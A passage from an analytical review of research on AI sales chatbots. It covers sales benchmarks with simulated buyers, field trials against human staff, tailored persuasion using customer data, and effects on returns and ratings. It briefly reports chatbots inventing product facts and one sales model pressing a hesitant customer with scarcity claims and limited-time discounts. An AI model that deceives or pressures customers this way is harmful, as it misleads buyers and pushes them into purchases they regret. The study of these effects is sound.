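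The measure also counts some successful selling as failure. Salespeople sometimes persuaded the shopper to accept a product above the original budget, and Murakhovs'ka and colleagues scored this as a wrong recommendation. GPT-4 checked the conversations against the catalog and guide and found unsupported claims in about a quarter of them, for both the bot and the salespeople. The bot sometimes invented facts, while the salespeople oversold products or answered questions without knowing the answer. The bot's model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

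### How a simulated sale becomes a score

Newer benchmarks use more resistant shoppers and run thousands of conversations. SalesLLM, which Tannenbaum used to choose his general model, has 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English for consumer goods and financial products. Its simulated customers range from cooperative to openly adversarial. Su and colleagues score each conversation by averaging a rating of the customer's buying intent and a rating of the seller's performance.

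A small model trained on 19,178 real marketing dialogues classifies the customer's final attitude, with 2 points for insults, 4 for a perfunctory response, 6 for no intention to buy, 8 for possible interest and 10 for a clear intention to buy. A language model then rates the selling from 0 to 10, based on commitments to buy, definite next steps, useful information about the customer's needs, and objections that the seller resolved. These count only when the customer's own words support them.

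If a customer shows possible interest and the selling earns 6 points, the score is 7. A customer with no intention of buying still contributes 6 points for intent, so an average score of 6 does not mean that 60% of customers would buy.

The scores agree well with people's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 2,000 conversations. But those people rated the same simulated conversations, so the agreement shows that the scoring is consistent, not that real customers would have behaved like the simulated ones.

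In Chinese, five of the 15 tested models scored above the 6.33 average of a group of human salespeople. The best two models reached 6.74. The salespeople had at least one year of experience, and Su and colleagues describe them as junior to intermediate. They caution that models do not match experts, but they did not test any experts. They also did not test human sellers in English.

Tannenbaum added the missing groups in English, with 12 sellers in each.

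| Seller | SalesLLM score in English |
|---|---:|
| People with 1 to 3 years of experience | 6.13 |
| Best general model | 6.21 |
| People with 5 or more years | 6.88 |
| Javo | 7.01 |

The general model scored about the same as the less experienced sellers and well below the experienced ones. Javo scored slightly above the experienced group, but that group had only 12 people and no published interval for its average, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

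SmartSalesBench, from Teja and colleagues at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, uses 12 simulated buyers and no human sellers. Each buyer has a budget, a fear and a reason to resist buying a Samsung phone. The benchmark counts a sale when the buyer uses a phrase such as "yes, go ahead" or responds positively soon after the seller mentions a payment link. Other scores measure how steadily the buyer resists and stays in character.

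Conversion in the main experiment ranged from 24.2% with one small model to 72.6% with another. Each model apparently played both seller and buyer, so a high rate can mean a persuasive seller or a buyer who gives in easily. Teja and colleagues attribute the highest rate to weak resistance. The buyers also behaved unlike most real phone customers. About half of the conversations with a loyal Apple customer ended in a Samsung purchase, compared with about a fifth of those with a business owner who had the largest budget.

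### What simulated buyers can predict

Su and colleagues tested every model with two simulated customers, one played by GPT-4o and the other by a model they had trained on sales conversations. The two sets of English scores had a correlation of 0.24, so one set accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation in Chinese was 0.57. One small model, GLM-4-9B, ranked first in Chinese with the trained customer and eighth with GPT-4o.

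With only 15 models, the English correlation has a wide interval, from about −0.3 to 0.7. Even so, a company could pick a different model as the best seller depending on which artificial customer it used. The human salespeople sold only to GPT-4o, which Su and colleagues found easier to persuade. GPT-4o also spoke as the seller in 17.4% of its turns, twice as often as the trained customer.

An overly polite simulated customer can also reward bad selling. In one follow-up conversation, the trained customer model asked for time to think. The sales model responded with a limited-time discount, claims about the product's popularity and a warning about scarcity, and the customer refused outright. When GPT-4o played the customer, it tended to respond politely to such pressure. A company that tuned its sales agent on GPT-4o alone might not discover that the agent's tactics drive people away.

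Tannenbaum's results allow a rough check of SalesLLM scores against real buyers. On SalesLLM, Javo scored 0.80 points above the best general model and 0.88 above the less experienced sellers. On the websites, its conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the general model's but only 0.5% higher than the associates', with an interval that excludes anything above 6%. If score differences translated directly into sales, the two leads would have been similar.

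The benchmark may understate how well people sell because its sellers worked from an unfamiliar product sheet, while the associates knew their own shops. A third of the associates also had three or more years of experience, and the visitors who chose to chat with them may have differed from the agent's. Whatever the reason, the benchmark lead over human sellers did not hold with real customers in the one trial that allows the comparison. Simulated buyers are more useful for finding specific faults before launch, such as unauthorized discounts, and for comparing versions of the same agent, though any promising version still needs a test with real customers.

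### Which human to compare with

The most useful comparison for a shop is between a chatbot and whoever would otherwise answer the customer. At night or in a foreign language, there is often nobody to answer. The 16.3% sales gain in Fang and colleagues' main experiment applies to this situation, though the discouraging message may have inflated it. However, UBC's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025), a university summary of research on livestream shopping, reports that virtual presenters hardly outperformed having no presenter, and that human presenters did better.

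Tannenbaum counted only visitors who arrived during staffed hours, which gave the associates their best conditions and left out the hours when an agent has the clearest advantage. Outside staffed hours, visitors in the human group saw a message form. Comparing all visitors in that group with all visitors offered Javo could have measured the choice facing a shop that staffs its chat only part of the day, between an agent at all hours and people for some of them.

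Average staff are the right comparison for a shop that plans to replace its whole team, but individual salespeople can differ widely. In the telephone experiment with loan offers, proficient workers sold about four times as much as inexperienced ones. A shop whose best salesperson handles most of the expensive orders should compare the chatbot with that person on those orders. Neither field experiment on chat made this comparison, so matching typical staff does not show that a chatbot would match experts.

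In future, the most important comparison may be between chatbots and staff who use AI themselves. Fang and colleagues cite research in which a language-model assistant raised customer-support workers' productivity by about 15%, and Tannenbaum notes that novices gained the most. If sales staff improve in the same way, a chatbot that matches them today could do worse than the same staff with an assistant. Fang and colleagues' combined service does not test this, because the chatbot and the human took turns instead of working on the same reply.

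A shop can also pass only some conversations to human staff. At Tannenbaum's costs, passing a conversation to a person adds about $3.40. For a sofa that earns the shop $340, this pays off if the person raises the chance of a sale by more than one percentage point. For a bottle of shampoo that earns $5, the chance would have to rise by more than 68 points.

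## How much user data adds

A shop's chatbot can ask customers what they want and also draw on their past orders, returns and earlier chats. Companies call many uses of this data personalization, including choosing a product, tailoring an argument and setting a price, but these affect sales in different ways.

A chatbot can use data about a customer to choose the product, the pitch or the price. If she wants running shoes, it might recommend a wide pair because she returned two narrow ones, stress the cushioning of the shoe it recommends to everyone because she once bought a knee support, or offer her 10% off because she usually waits for sales. An experiment that switched on all three at once could show whether the data raised sales, but not which use of it was responsible. The difference matters to the shop because a discount can persuade more customers to buy and still lose money.

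There is the least evidence about personalized prices. Fang and colleagues kept prices the same for both groups in all their experiments, and none of the message experiments below varied prices, so these results cannot show how customers would react to a chatbot that set a different price for each person.

### Purchase history and better-fitting products

No published field test appears to compare a shopping chatbot's sales with and without purchase history or memory. The closest evidence comes from product rankings and tests of whole shopping systems.

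*Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) reports a test with millions of shoppers in 25 markets. The test added a summary of each person's older shopping behavior to the system that ranks products. This helped overall, but in search the customer's query mostly determined which products were relevant, often overriding long-term tastes. In a chat, customers also say what they are looking for, so their history may add less there than on a page of suggestions, except for facts they forget to mention, such as their shoe width.

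The Chinese retailer JD.com tested a complete AI search tool, described in *CogSearch* (2026). Over two weeks, shoppers with access to the tool had a conversion rate 0.41% higher on average than shoppers with ordinary search. The gain exceeded 30% for harder decisions, such as choosing gifts or comparing functions. But people with the tool also typed 25% more long queries, so the shoppers making harder decisions may have differed between the two groups. The test compared the whole tool with ordinary search, so it does not show how much user data contributed.

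A chatbot can also gather more information by asking for it. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) tested an assistant that asked shoppers more about what they wanted before recommending anything. Conversations became longer, but the small rise in conversion was not statistically significant. Some shoppers may leave before the extra questions lead to a better recommendation.

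*Personalization Matters* (2026) tested a shopping agent with and without memory, but measured the quality of its replies rather than sales. Across 99 dialogues, the agent scored lower without memory. A short summary of earlier exchanges worked about as well as the summary plus retrieved passages, so a shop may not need to give a chatbot everything a customer has written.

### An experiment that would isolate the argument

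To test the effect of a tailored argument, the shop should choose the product and price before assigning the customer to a group. Otherwise the profile could change what the chatbot recommends as well as how it describes the product. The shop would then randomly assign each customer to talk to the same model given no stored profile, the customer's own profile, or a wrong one. The wrong profile should be invented so that the chatbot cannot reveal one customer's purchases to another.

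These invented conversion rates show why the experiment needs all three groups.

| Possible result | No profile | Own profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An accurate profile helps | 8.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Any profile helps | 8.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Only mistakes matter | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |

If even a wrong profile increases sales, the gain does not come from knowing the customer. The chatbot may instead write longer replies or seem more attentive when it has a profile. If wrong profiles reduce sales but accurate ones do not increase them, a company that compared the two would see an 11% advantage for accurate profiles and might wrongly credit it to tailoring.

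The chatbot in the group without a profile would still respond to what customers say. In the sponsored-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that models linked promoted books to tastes the reader had just described. Comparing the groups with and without a profile would therefore measure what stored data adds to an ordinary conversation, which a shop needs to know before it collects and protects that data.

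An experiment measuring how much user data adds to a chatbot's sales would have to be large. In Fang and colleagues' pre-sale experiment, 7.35% of the chatbot's customers bought something. From that baseline, an experiment would need about 21,000 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase, and about 81,000 per group for a 5% increase. A big platform could recruit that many customers in a few months, but a laboratory could not.

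No published sales experiment appears to include all three groups. The closest large test with real purchases compared AI-written messages with messages written by staff.

### Push messages to 13.7 million customers

In December 2023, the retail platform that Fang and colleagues studied tested AI-written push notifications. The researchers analyzed the first day, which covered 13,715,528 customers. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for the control group, or one for every 3,400 people. As a precaution, the platform sent AI-written messages to only about 40% of the treatment group, and the rest received staff-written ones.

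The table gives relative changes, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column shows each change divided by 0.40, to estimate the effect on customers who received an AI-written message.

| Outcome | Whole treatment group | Customers who received AI messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks on the message | +3.1% (2.3 to 3.9) | +7.7% (5.7 to 9.7) |
| Conversion rate | +3.0% (0.3 to 5.6) | +7.4% (0.8 to 13.9) |
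| Sales per customer | +1.6% (−4.8 to 8.0) | +4.0% (−11.9 to 19.9) |

The messages drew more clicks and probably more buyers, but they could have either raised or lowered sales. Dividing by 0.40 increases the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor, so it does not make the sales result more convincing. The gains are also small in absolute terms. About 163 of every 100,000 control customers bought something that day, and the treatment group had about five more buyers per 100,000.

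Like the earlier calculation for chat users, the rescaling assumes that the treatment did not affect people who did not receive it, which is likely here. Fang and colleagues also assume that the platform chose the 40% at random. If it started with less active customers, the estimated number of extra buyers would still be right, but the percentage increase would be larger than estimated, because those customers would have bought less without the treatment.

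The bigger problem is that the AI messages differed from the staff's in several ways. A model wrote them, and there were nearly 2.7 million versions, roughly one per recipient. Some versions may have suited their recipients better. But the paper's illustration shows several AI-written messages for the same product, and that variety alone could attract attention. Better writing or novelty could also explain the clicks, especially on the first day.

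The effects were concentrated among customers who had spent less in the previous month. Purchase history does not easily explain this, because the platform had fewer recent purchases from which to learn about them. But it might have known their tastes from browsing, and frequent buyers may have needed no encouragement.

The platform could have separated the effect of matching messages to customers from the effects of authorship and variety by sending a third group the same AI-written messages, shuffled among customers. If the shuffled messages had sold as well as the originals, the platform could have skipped the tailoring and written a large set of varied messages.

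### Tailored advertisements in search

In a test on Douyin, *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) added search advertisement titles tailored to people's interests. The existing system already used AI-written titles, so the comparison is less confounded by whether a person or an AI wrote them. One language model summarized each advertisement, a second combined the advertisements a person had clicked into an interest profile, and a third rewrote the title to suit that profile. For example, an office worker might see a product described as a must-have for office workers.

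The system grouped users with similar interests and wrote titles only for the groups most likely to care about a product, because writing one for every pair of person and advertisement would have cost too much. The tailored titles raised an internal advertising metric called Adss by 0.476%. The researchers consider this increase statistically convincing, but Adss isn't a count of purchases. The result still suggests that tailoring may add much less than the push-message figures imply when a platform already has good AI-written text.

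Advertisers can also tailor a message without knowing anything about the person beyond the current search. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) compared advertisements written for particular search terms with text from a template, across 10,000 terms. On mobile phones, the tailored advertisements got 8% more clicks, but they also appeared more often, and the share of appearances that led to a click did not rise significantly. The new text seems to have helped mainly by getting the search engine to show the advertisements more often, which is useful to a seller but is not evidence that people found them more persuasive.

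### Advertisements matched to personality

Personality is a popular basis for tailoring because companies can try to infer it from people's online activity. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line advertisements for an invented phone with 400 US participants. GPT-3.5 wrote two of them, one for people high in openness (an interest in new ideas and experiences) and one for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed). Human-written advertisements from earlier research targeted the same traits.

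Each participant rated one advertisement, then chose a favorite from all four and filled in a personality questionnaire. The researchers called participants "matched" if they scored high on the trait their advertisement targeted. The table shows how likely participants said they were to buy the phone, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Advertisement | Matched readers | Other readers | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
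| Openness, written by AI | 4.14 | 3.69 | 0.02 |
| Openness, written by people | 4.33 | 3.68 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism, written by AI | 3.77 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism, written by people | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.54 |

Each row of the openness results compares different people reading the same advertisement. Meguellati and colleagues interpret these results as showing a strong benefit from personalization, but open people may be keener on any new phone. If so, they would also have given higher ratings than less open people to an advertisement about its battery. The study had no untailored advertisement to check this.

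The participants' choices raise the same doubt, because the two openness advertisements received 58% of them and may simply have been better advertisements for a new phone. The AI-written pair received 51.1% of the choices and the human-written pair 48.9%. This suggests that the model wrote about as well as people did, but it does not show whether targeting a trait helped either pair.

A company would also have to infer people's traits, since few customers fill in a personality questionnaire before shopping. Its guesses would sometimes be wrong, and for neuroticism even accurate information produced no gain. Participants also only stated their intention to buy a fictional phone.

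In a second experiment with 800 people, the researchers used general sales principles, such as expert endorsement and popularity, instead of tailoring advertisements to personality. Participants preferred the AI-made advertisement to the human-made one 59.1% of the time, which shows that AI-made advertisements can do well without any data about the reader. The result does not show that general appeals work better than tailored ones, because no advertisement was tailored, newer models wrote the text, and an image generator supplied the pictures.

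### What happens when the profile is wrong

Experiments outside selling have used the comparison groups that the sales studies lack. In four early studies with 1,788 people, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that personalized ChatGPT messages were more persuasive than generic ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Newer experiments have found smaller and less consistent gains from personalization.

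*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes closest to the ideal design, though it measured donations rather than sales. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some targeted the reader's age group, sex, political leaning and religiosity, and some targeted someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. People wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

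In the first experiment, accurate tailoring did not significantly increase donations over generic posts, but false tailoring reduced them. In the second, accurate tailoring increased donations by about a quarter of a cent per post. Accurately tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones.

The researchers used the same AI-written posts both times, so better AI tailoring cannot explain the change. But the human writers in the second experiment were different. They were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a bonus for the most successful posts. Chance could also explain why only one experiment found a gain.

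The ratings in the second experiment show most clearly why a generic comparison group matters. On a scale of 1 to 7, readers rated the persuasiveness of the AI-written posts at 4.94 when generic, 4.93 when accurately tailored and 4.55 when tailored to the wrong profile. The wrong profile lowered the ratings, and accurate tailoring did not raise them. Without the generic posts, the gap between 4.93 and 4.55 would have looked like a benefit from tailoring.

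### Chatbots that know something about the user

Unlike a donation post, which is a single message, a chatbot can respond to questions. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified foods with a chatbot based on DeepSeek. The chatbot received the person's demographics, their views on the risks, both, or neither. Across all groups, the average attitude rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

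Of the three kinds of profile tested, only the combined profile produced a significantly larger rise than the generic chat, by 0.19 points (p = 0.031). That difference would not be significant after a simple correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.017. The combined-profile group also started lower. In the researchers' model, it was 0.16 points below the generic group before the chat and only 0.04 points above it afterwards, so part of the apparent benefit may be a low-scoring group catching up. The case for combining profiles is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

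*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that tailoring made a chatbot less persuasive. In the experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on the budget for an imaginary flood barrier. They read an expert recommendation and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone.

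For some participants, the assistant explained those arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. For some, it also used a warm tone with praise and emojis. The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. When the neutral assistant added personal references, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, with an interval from roughly 1 to 14. The assistant with both personal references and a warm tone was about as persuasive as the neutral one without references.

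The assistant's style, however, made no detectable difference to people's choices. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The petition experiments showed a similar gap between opinions and actions.

The experiment tested a narrow kind of tailoring. Using a gardening analogy to discuss a flood budget with a gardener does not make the budget more relevant to them. A shopping chatbot could use facts relevant to the purchase, such as the size of a customer's kitchen, and these might persuade people even if references to hobbies do not.

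### Why tailoring helps in some experiments and not others

Tailoring adds less when the generic argument is already strong. Most people who buy a dishwasher want it to clean well, run quietly and last, so a chatbot can make a good case without knowing who is asking. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that several large studies found little benefit from targeting individuals once the generic prompt was strong. The chat about modified foods fits this pattern, because it shifted attitudes by 0.85 points on average and the best profile added at most about 0.2.

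The choice of comparison can also create an apparent gain. Yazan and colleagues describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which all participants received personalized answers. A later analysis suggested that personalization was the most effective strategy, but a further experiment that included an untailored group found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers. Another well-known result, described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, is that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading an opponent in a debate than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the data, so the 81.2% doesn't measure the effect of the data alone.

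Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between models and people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the 12 used personalized messages, so the result provides almost no evidence about how much tailoring adds.

Poor profiles are another reason for weak results. Age and sex reveal little about which vacuum cleaner someone needs, and Chen and colleagues used click histories because they considered such simple attributes inadequate. Purchase histories contain errors too. A man who buys a stroller for his sister may get recommendations for baby products for months, and the purchases of a family that shares an account can look like one person's.

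These mistakes can cancel the benefit of correct guesses. Suppose an accurate profile raises conversion by 0.5 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 1 point. Tailoring raises conversion overall only if more than two thirds of the profiles are right. The donation experiments probably overstate the usual harm, because they deliberately gave people messages meant for someone very different, and most errors in a shop would be milder. A chatbot can limit the damage by asking whether an old purchase is still relevant before basing an argument on it.

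People may also resist a message when they notice that it uses their personal data. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds may have shown participants that the message was meant to persuade them. They did not test this, and their other explanation is at least as plausible. The analogies added about 21 words but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the argument. Participants had also supplied the background information themselves a few minutes earlier, so seeing it used can't have surprised them much.

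The feeling of being watched cannot explain all the weak results, because people who saw the donation posts or used the chatbot on modified foods were not told that the messages were tailored. A shop could test the effect of this feeling directly by giving two groups of customers the same tailored argument about the same shoes. One chatbot would stress the cushioning, and the other would add that it did so because the customer had bought a knee support in March.

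## Returns and ratings after the sale

Chatbots raised sales in several field experiments, but customers who regret a purchase may return it, cancel the booking, complain or leave a bad rating. Fang and colleagues tracked returns and ratings for four uses of language models on their retail platform. Tannenbaum tracked returns, cancellations and complaints on the 100 websites that tested Javo. Neither study found a clear rise in any of these, but both could have missed one among people who would not have bought without the language model.

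### Four experiments on the retail platform

Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and counted ratings of four or five stars out of five as positive. They report only relative changes, because the platform wanted to keep its actual rates secret. For example, a 4.5% rise in positive ratings could mean that their share of all ratings rose from 85% to 88.8%. The intervals in this table are calculated from the published standard errors.

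| Use of the language model | Change in return rate (95% interval) | Buyers | Change in share of positive ratings (95% interval) | Buyers who rated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-sale chatbot | +2.1% (−9.3 to +13.5) | 3,076 | +4.5% (−0.3 to +9.4) | 1,008 |
| Search queries | −1.4% (−4.4 to +1.6) | 163,381 | +0.3% (−0.5 to +1.1) | 26,209 |
| Product descriptions | −3.9% (−6.6 to −1.1) | 210,155 | −0.4% (−1.1 to +0.2) | 31,916 |
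| Push messages | −11.4% (−19.1 to −3.7) | 22,425 | −1.7% (−4.1 to +0.7) | 2,853 |

The pre-sale chatbot had no detectable effect on returns. Its customers gave slightly more positive ratings, but the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). Even if none of the four uses had any effect, at least one of the table's eight comparisons would have a p-value below 0.1 by chance more than half the time.

The estimate of the chatbot's effect on returns uses only the 3,076 people who bought something, out of 44,614 in the experiment. About 930 of these buyers were in the control group and 2,140 in the chatbot group. If 5% of orders were returned, the control group would have about 47 returns, and ten more or fewer would change its return rate by about a fifth.

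The published interval is surprisingly narrow for so few buyers. At a 5% return rate, chance alone would produce a margin of about 33%, but the published margin is 11%. A margin that small would require a return rate of about 30%. The same calculation suggests return rates of around 10% or less in the other three experiments. Either customers who ask questions before buying return goods unusually often, or the true uncertainty is greater than reported. With a return rate of 10%, the interval would run from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 25%.

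### What an unchanged average can hide

The average return rate combines marginal buyers with people who would have bought anyway. At the platform's conversion rates, 604 of 10,000 customers buy without the chatbot and 735 buy with it, so 131 are marginal buyers. Suppose each buyer places one order, and the return rate is 5% without the chatbot and 6% with it. The number of returns rises from about 30 to 44. If the 604 other buyers behave as before, the marginal buyers account for the 14 additional returns:

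marginal buyers' return rate = (735 × 6% − 604 × 5%) / 131 = 10.6%

A one-percentage-point rise in the average return rate can therefore mean that marginal buyers return their orders more than twice as often as other buyers. The average can also stay the same while the two groups' return rates move in opposite directions.

| Possible result with the chatbot | Other buyers' return rate | Marginal buyers' return rate | Average |
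|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No difference between the groups | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Marginal buyers return more | 5.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Marginal buyers return more, others less | 4.0% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the chatbot helps some customers choose better and talks others into buying things they do not want, but the return rate is the same as without the chatbot.

An increase from 5% to 6% is a 20% relative rise, which is outside Fang and colleagues' published interval. At the upper end of that interval, the marginal buyers, those the chatbot won over, would return orders about 1.8 times as often as other buyers, and at the lower end about half as often. These ratios do not depend on the platform's actual return rate, but they assume that the other buyers behaved as before. With the wider interval for a 10% return rate, the marginal buyers could have returned almost nothing or as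 much as 2.4 times the usual share. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether these buyers were content.

Returns are very unlikely to have cancelled out the sales gain. In the example with a 6% return rate, customers keep 691 orders with the chatbot and 574 without it, a rise of 20%. The return rate with the chatbot would have to reach about 22% before customers kept no more orders than they did without it. A shop could still lose some of its profit on postage and on goods it cannot resell.

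### Fewer returns after descriptions and push messages

The average return rate fell by 3.9% after the platform added model-written product descriptions, which is the best evidence that a language model helped people choose. The descriptions raised the conversion rate by 1.3%, so even if the additional buyers had kept everything, they could have lowered the return rate by only about 1.3%. The rest of the fall must have come from other customers, who either bought more suitable products or knew better what to expect.

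Fang and colleagues also attribute the larger fall in returns after push messages to better decisions, but this is less convincing. Only about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages, so if the platform chose those customers at random, the 11.4% fall implies a fall of about 28% among them. That is a very large effect for a notification customers read in a few seconds. Additional buyers could explain at most about 3 percentage points of the 11.4% fall, and ratings did not improve.

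The messages may instead have led people to different kinds of products. Shoppers return clothes that do not fit, for example, but have less reason to return a kitchen sponge. If the new messages drew attention away from clothes, returns would fall even if nobody made a better choice. Comparing returns within each product category would help test this.

### Returns, cancellations and complaints on 100 websites

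Tannenbaum set limits on how much each of these outcomes could rise before he would count the Javo trial as a failure. All three were slightly lower with Javo than with no agent.

| Outcome | No agent | Javo | Largest rise allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of orders returned | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.5 points |
| Share of bookings canceled | 12.2% | 11.9% | 0.5 points |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

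He used non-inferiority tests, as in his comparison of Javo with human staff. He reports that all three outcomes passed but does not give the intervals. They can be estimated roughly by assuming that traffic was spread evenly across the sites and that 2.2% of visitors bought something, as he had planned. The margin of error for returns would then be about 0.25 percentage points, well within the limit. For cancellations, which concern only the 25 travel sites, it would be about 0.6 points, so the interval would end at a rise of about 0.3 points, which would still pass, but by less.

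The limit for returns is less strict than it looks. Javo raised the conversion rate by 8.0%, so about eight of every 108 buyers would not have bought without it. If the other buyers behaved as before, a rise in the return rate from 4.1% to 4.6% would mean that those eight returned about 11% of their orders. The reported rates imply about 3%, but this figure is very uncertain, because a small error in the overall return rate becomes a large one when attributed to so few buyers.

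The complaint rate is also diluted, because Tannenbaum divides complaints by all visitors, and only about 8% of those offered Javo wrote to it. The allowed rise of 0.05 complaints per 1,000 visitors would be a 25% increase across the site, or about 0.6 more complaints per 1,000 chat users. An agent could also reduce the count by answering frustrated customers who would otherwise have complained to the shop.

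The trial ended on September 30, and the plan counts refunds and cancellations for 30 days after that. The paper was online by October 20, so its figures cannot cover the whole period. Both groups had the same cutoff, so the missing days do not necessarily favor Javo. Even the full period would be short for travel, since someone who books a February holiday in September may cancel in January. If Javo mainly persuaded hesitant travelers, their cancellations could come after the counting period.

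Tannenbaum reports these three outcomes only for Javo and the group with no agent, so his results do not show whether Javo's customers kept their purchases as often as those who dealt with GPT-5.2 or human staff.

### Livestream selling before language models

Older research on livestream selling suggests that an assistant's effect on returns depends on the kind of conversation. In a 2021 experiment by Wang and colleagues, viewers could ask an assistant about products while a human host was selling them. The return rate was 12.55% lower among buyers with access to the assistant (interval roughly 3% to 22%). This estimate is based on 35,164 buyers, more than ten times as many as the estimate for the pre-sale chatbot.

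Orders rose by only 3.0%, so even if every additional buyer kept everything, that would explain less than a quarter of the fall in returns. Wang and colleagues also tried to correct statistically for the assistant's effect on who bought, and still found fewer returns. They attribute the fall to the assistant supplying details that hosts leave out when they hurry viewers into buying and stress a product's benefits.

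The more detailed results provide only limited support for this explanation. Returns fell significantly for new products, which had no reviews, but not for others, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The estimated effect for buyers from popular hosts is almost three times the overall effect (coefficients of −0.401 and −0.139), which is difficult to reconcile with the fact that nearly all the buyers (34,556 of 35,164) bought from those hosts. The two analyses may have used different scales.

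Viewers who opened the assistant themselves returned fewer products than the control group, but those who had only triggered its offer of help by posting a comment did not. Wang and colleagues warn that this comparison is not causal, because people who look for information before buying may choose more carefully anyway.

Livestream selling by human hosts seems to have the opposite effect on returns. *Boon or Bane* examined a leading retailer before and after Alibaba introduced livestreaming in July 2017. Livestreaming raised the value of sales by 107% and the value of returns by 142%, so the returned share of sales rose by about 17%, for example from 10% to 11.7%. The marginal-buyer calculation, applied to money instead of buyers, implies that the return rate was about a third higher on the additional sales than on the earlier sales. Livestreaming was not randomly assigned, so the estimates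 depend on how well the study accounted for other changes at the time.

Feng, Rong and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of live interaction in *When Persuasion Is Too Persuasive*. They compared returns after live sessions with returns after reruns, which had the same content but no exchange between host and viewers, according to UCAS's *Prof. Xin Tian's Co-authored Paper Published Online in Production and Operations Management*. They argue that live interaction persuades people to buy products they later return. Rerun viewers may also be in less of a hurry than a live audience, which could affect their returns too.

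Human sales chat is a closer precedent for today's chatbots. *Impact of Live Chat on Purchase in Electronic Markets* estimated that live chat with sellers on Alibaba raised the probability of buying a tablet by 15.99%, after adjusting for keen buyers being more likely to start a chat. The estimate does not show how many of the additional tablets were returned.

Depending on its prompt, a language model can answer questions, as the livestream assistant does, or press for a quick decision, as a host does. No published field experiment appears to compare returns after the two approaches. Comparing them would show much more about regret than comparing a chatbot to no service, because a single chatbot may both answer questions and press for a decision.

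### Why returns and ratings understate regret

Many people keep things they wish they had not bought. Returning a cheap product is hardly worth the trouble of finding the packaging, printing a label and going to a drop-off point. Half of the buyers spent about $7 or less in the product-description experiment and about $8 or less in the push-message experiment.

The effort of returning a product seems to affect how many customers get refunds. In *When AI Decides*, an experiment with nearly a million customers, Fang, Yuan and Zhang tested AI-generated offers of a partial refund that let customers keep the product. The control group had to ship products back for a full refund. The offers increased the total amount refunded, although each was for less than the full price, so more customers presumably got money back. Some of them probably had no complaint about the product, because the researchers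 also saw signs that customers took strategic advantage of the offers.

Return rules differ between shops too. Frei, Zhang and colleagues point out in *What factors drive product returns in omnichannel retail?* that customer-friendly policies lead to more returns. Javo's 4.0% return rate therefore cannot be compared with that of a chatbot in another shop. Comparing groups within one shop avoids this problem, because both groups face the same rules.

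Comparing return rates can show whether a chatbot increases regret, even when most buyers who regret a purchase keep it. Suppose 25% of buyers regret their purchase and one in five of those returns it. The return rate is then 5%. If a chatbot raises regret to 30% and the same share of those buyers return the product, the return rate rises to 6%. Both rates increase by a fifth, but the increase in returns is harder to detect because returns are less common than regret.

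Comparing return rates is misleading if a chatbot changes how often buyers return things they regret buying. That could easily have happened on the retail platform, where the customers whom the chatbot persuaded to buy seem to have placed smaller orders than other customers. A person who regrets a $10 purchase is less likely to return it than one who regrets a $50 purchase, so returns would understate regret most among the persuaded customers. Comparing orders of similar value would help, although the chatbot may also have influenced how much people spent.

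Customers cannot return some purchases, even if they regret them. Fifteen of the sites in Tannenbaum's trial sold services, such as language courses, home repairs and financial advice. A customer may be able to cancel a course before it starts, but cannot return the lessons after finding them useless. Hotel cancellations are also a poor measure of regret, because people often cancel when their plans change, and guests who dislike the room on arrival usually have to pay for it anyway.

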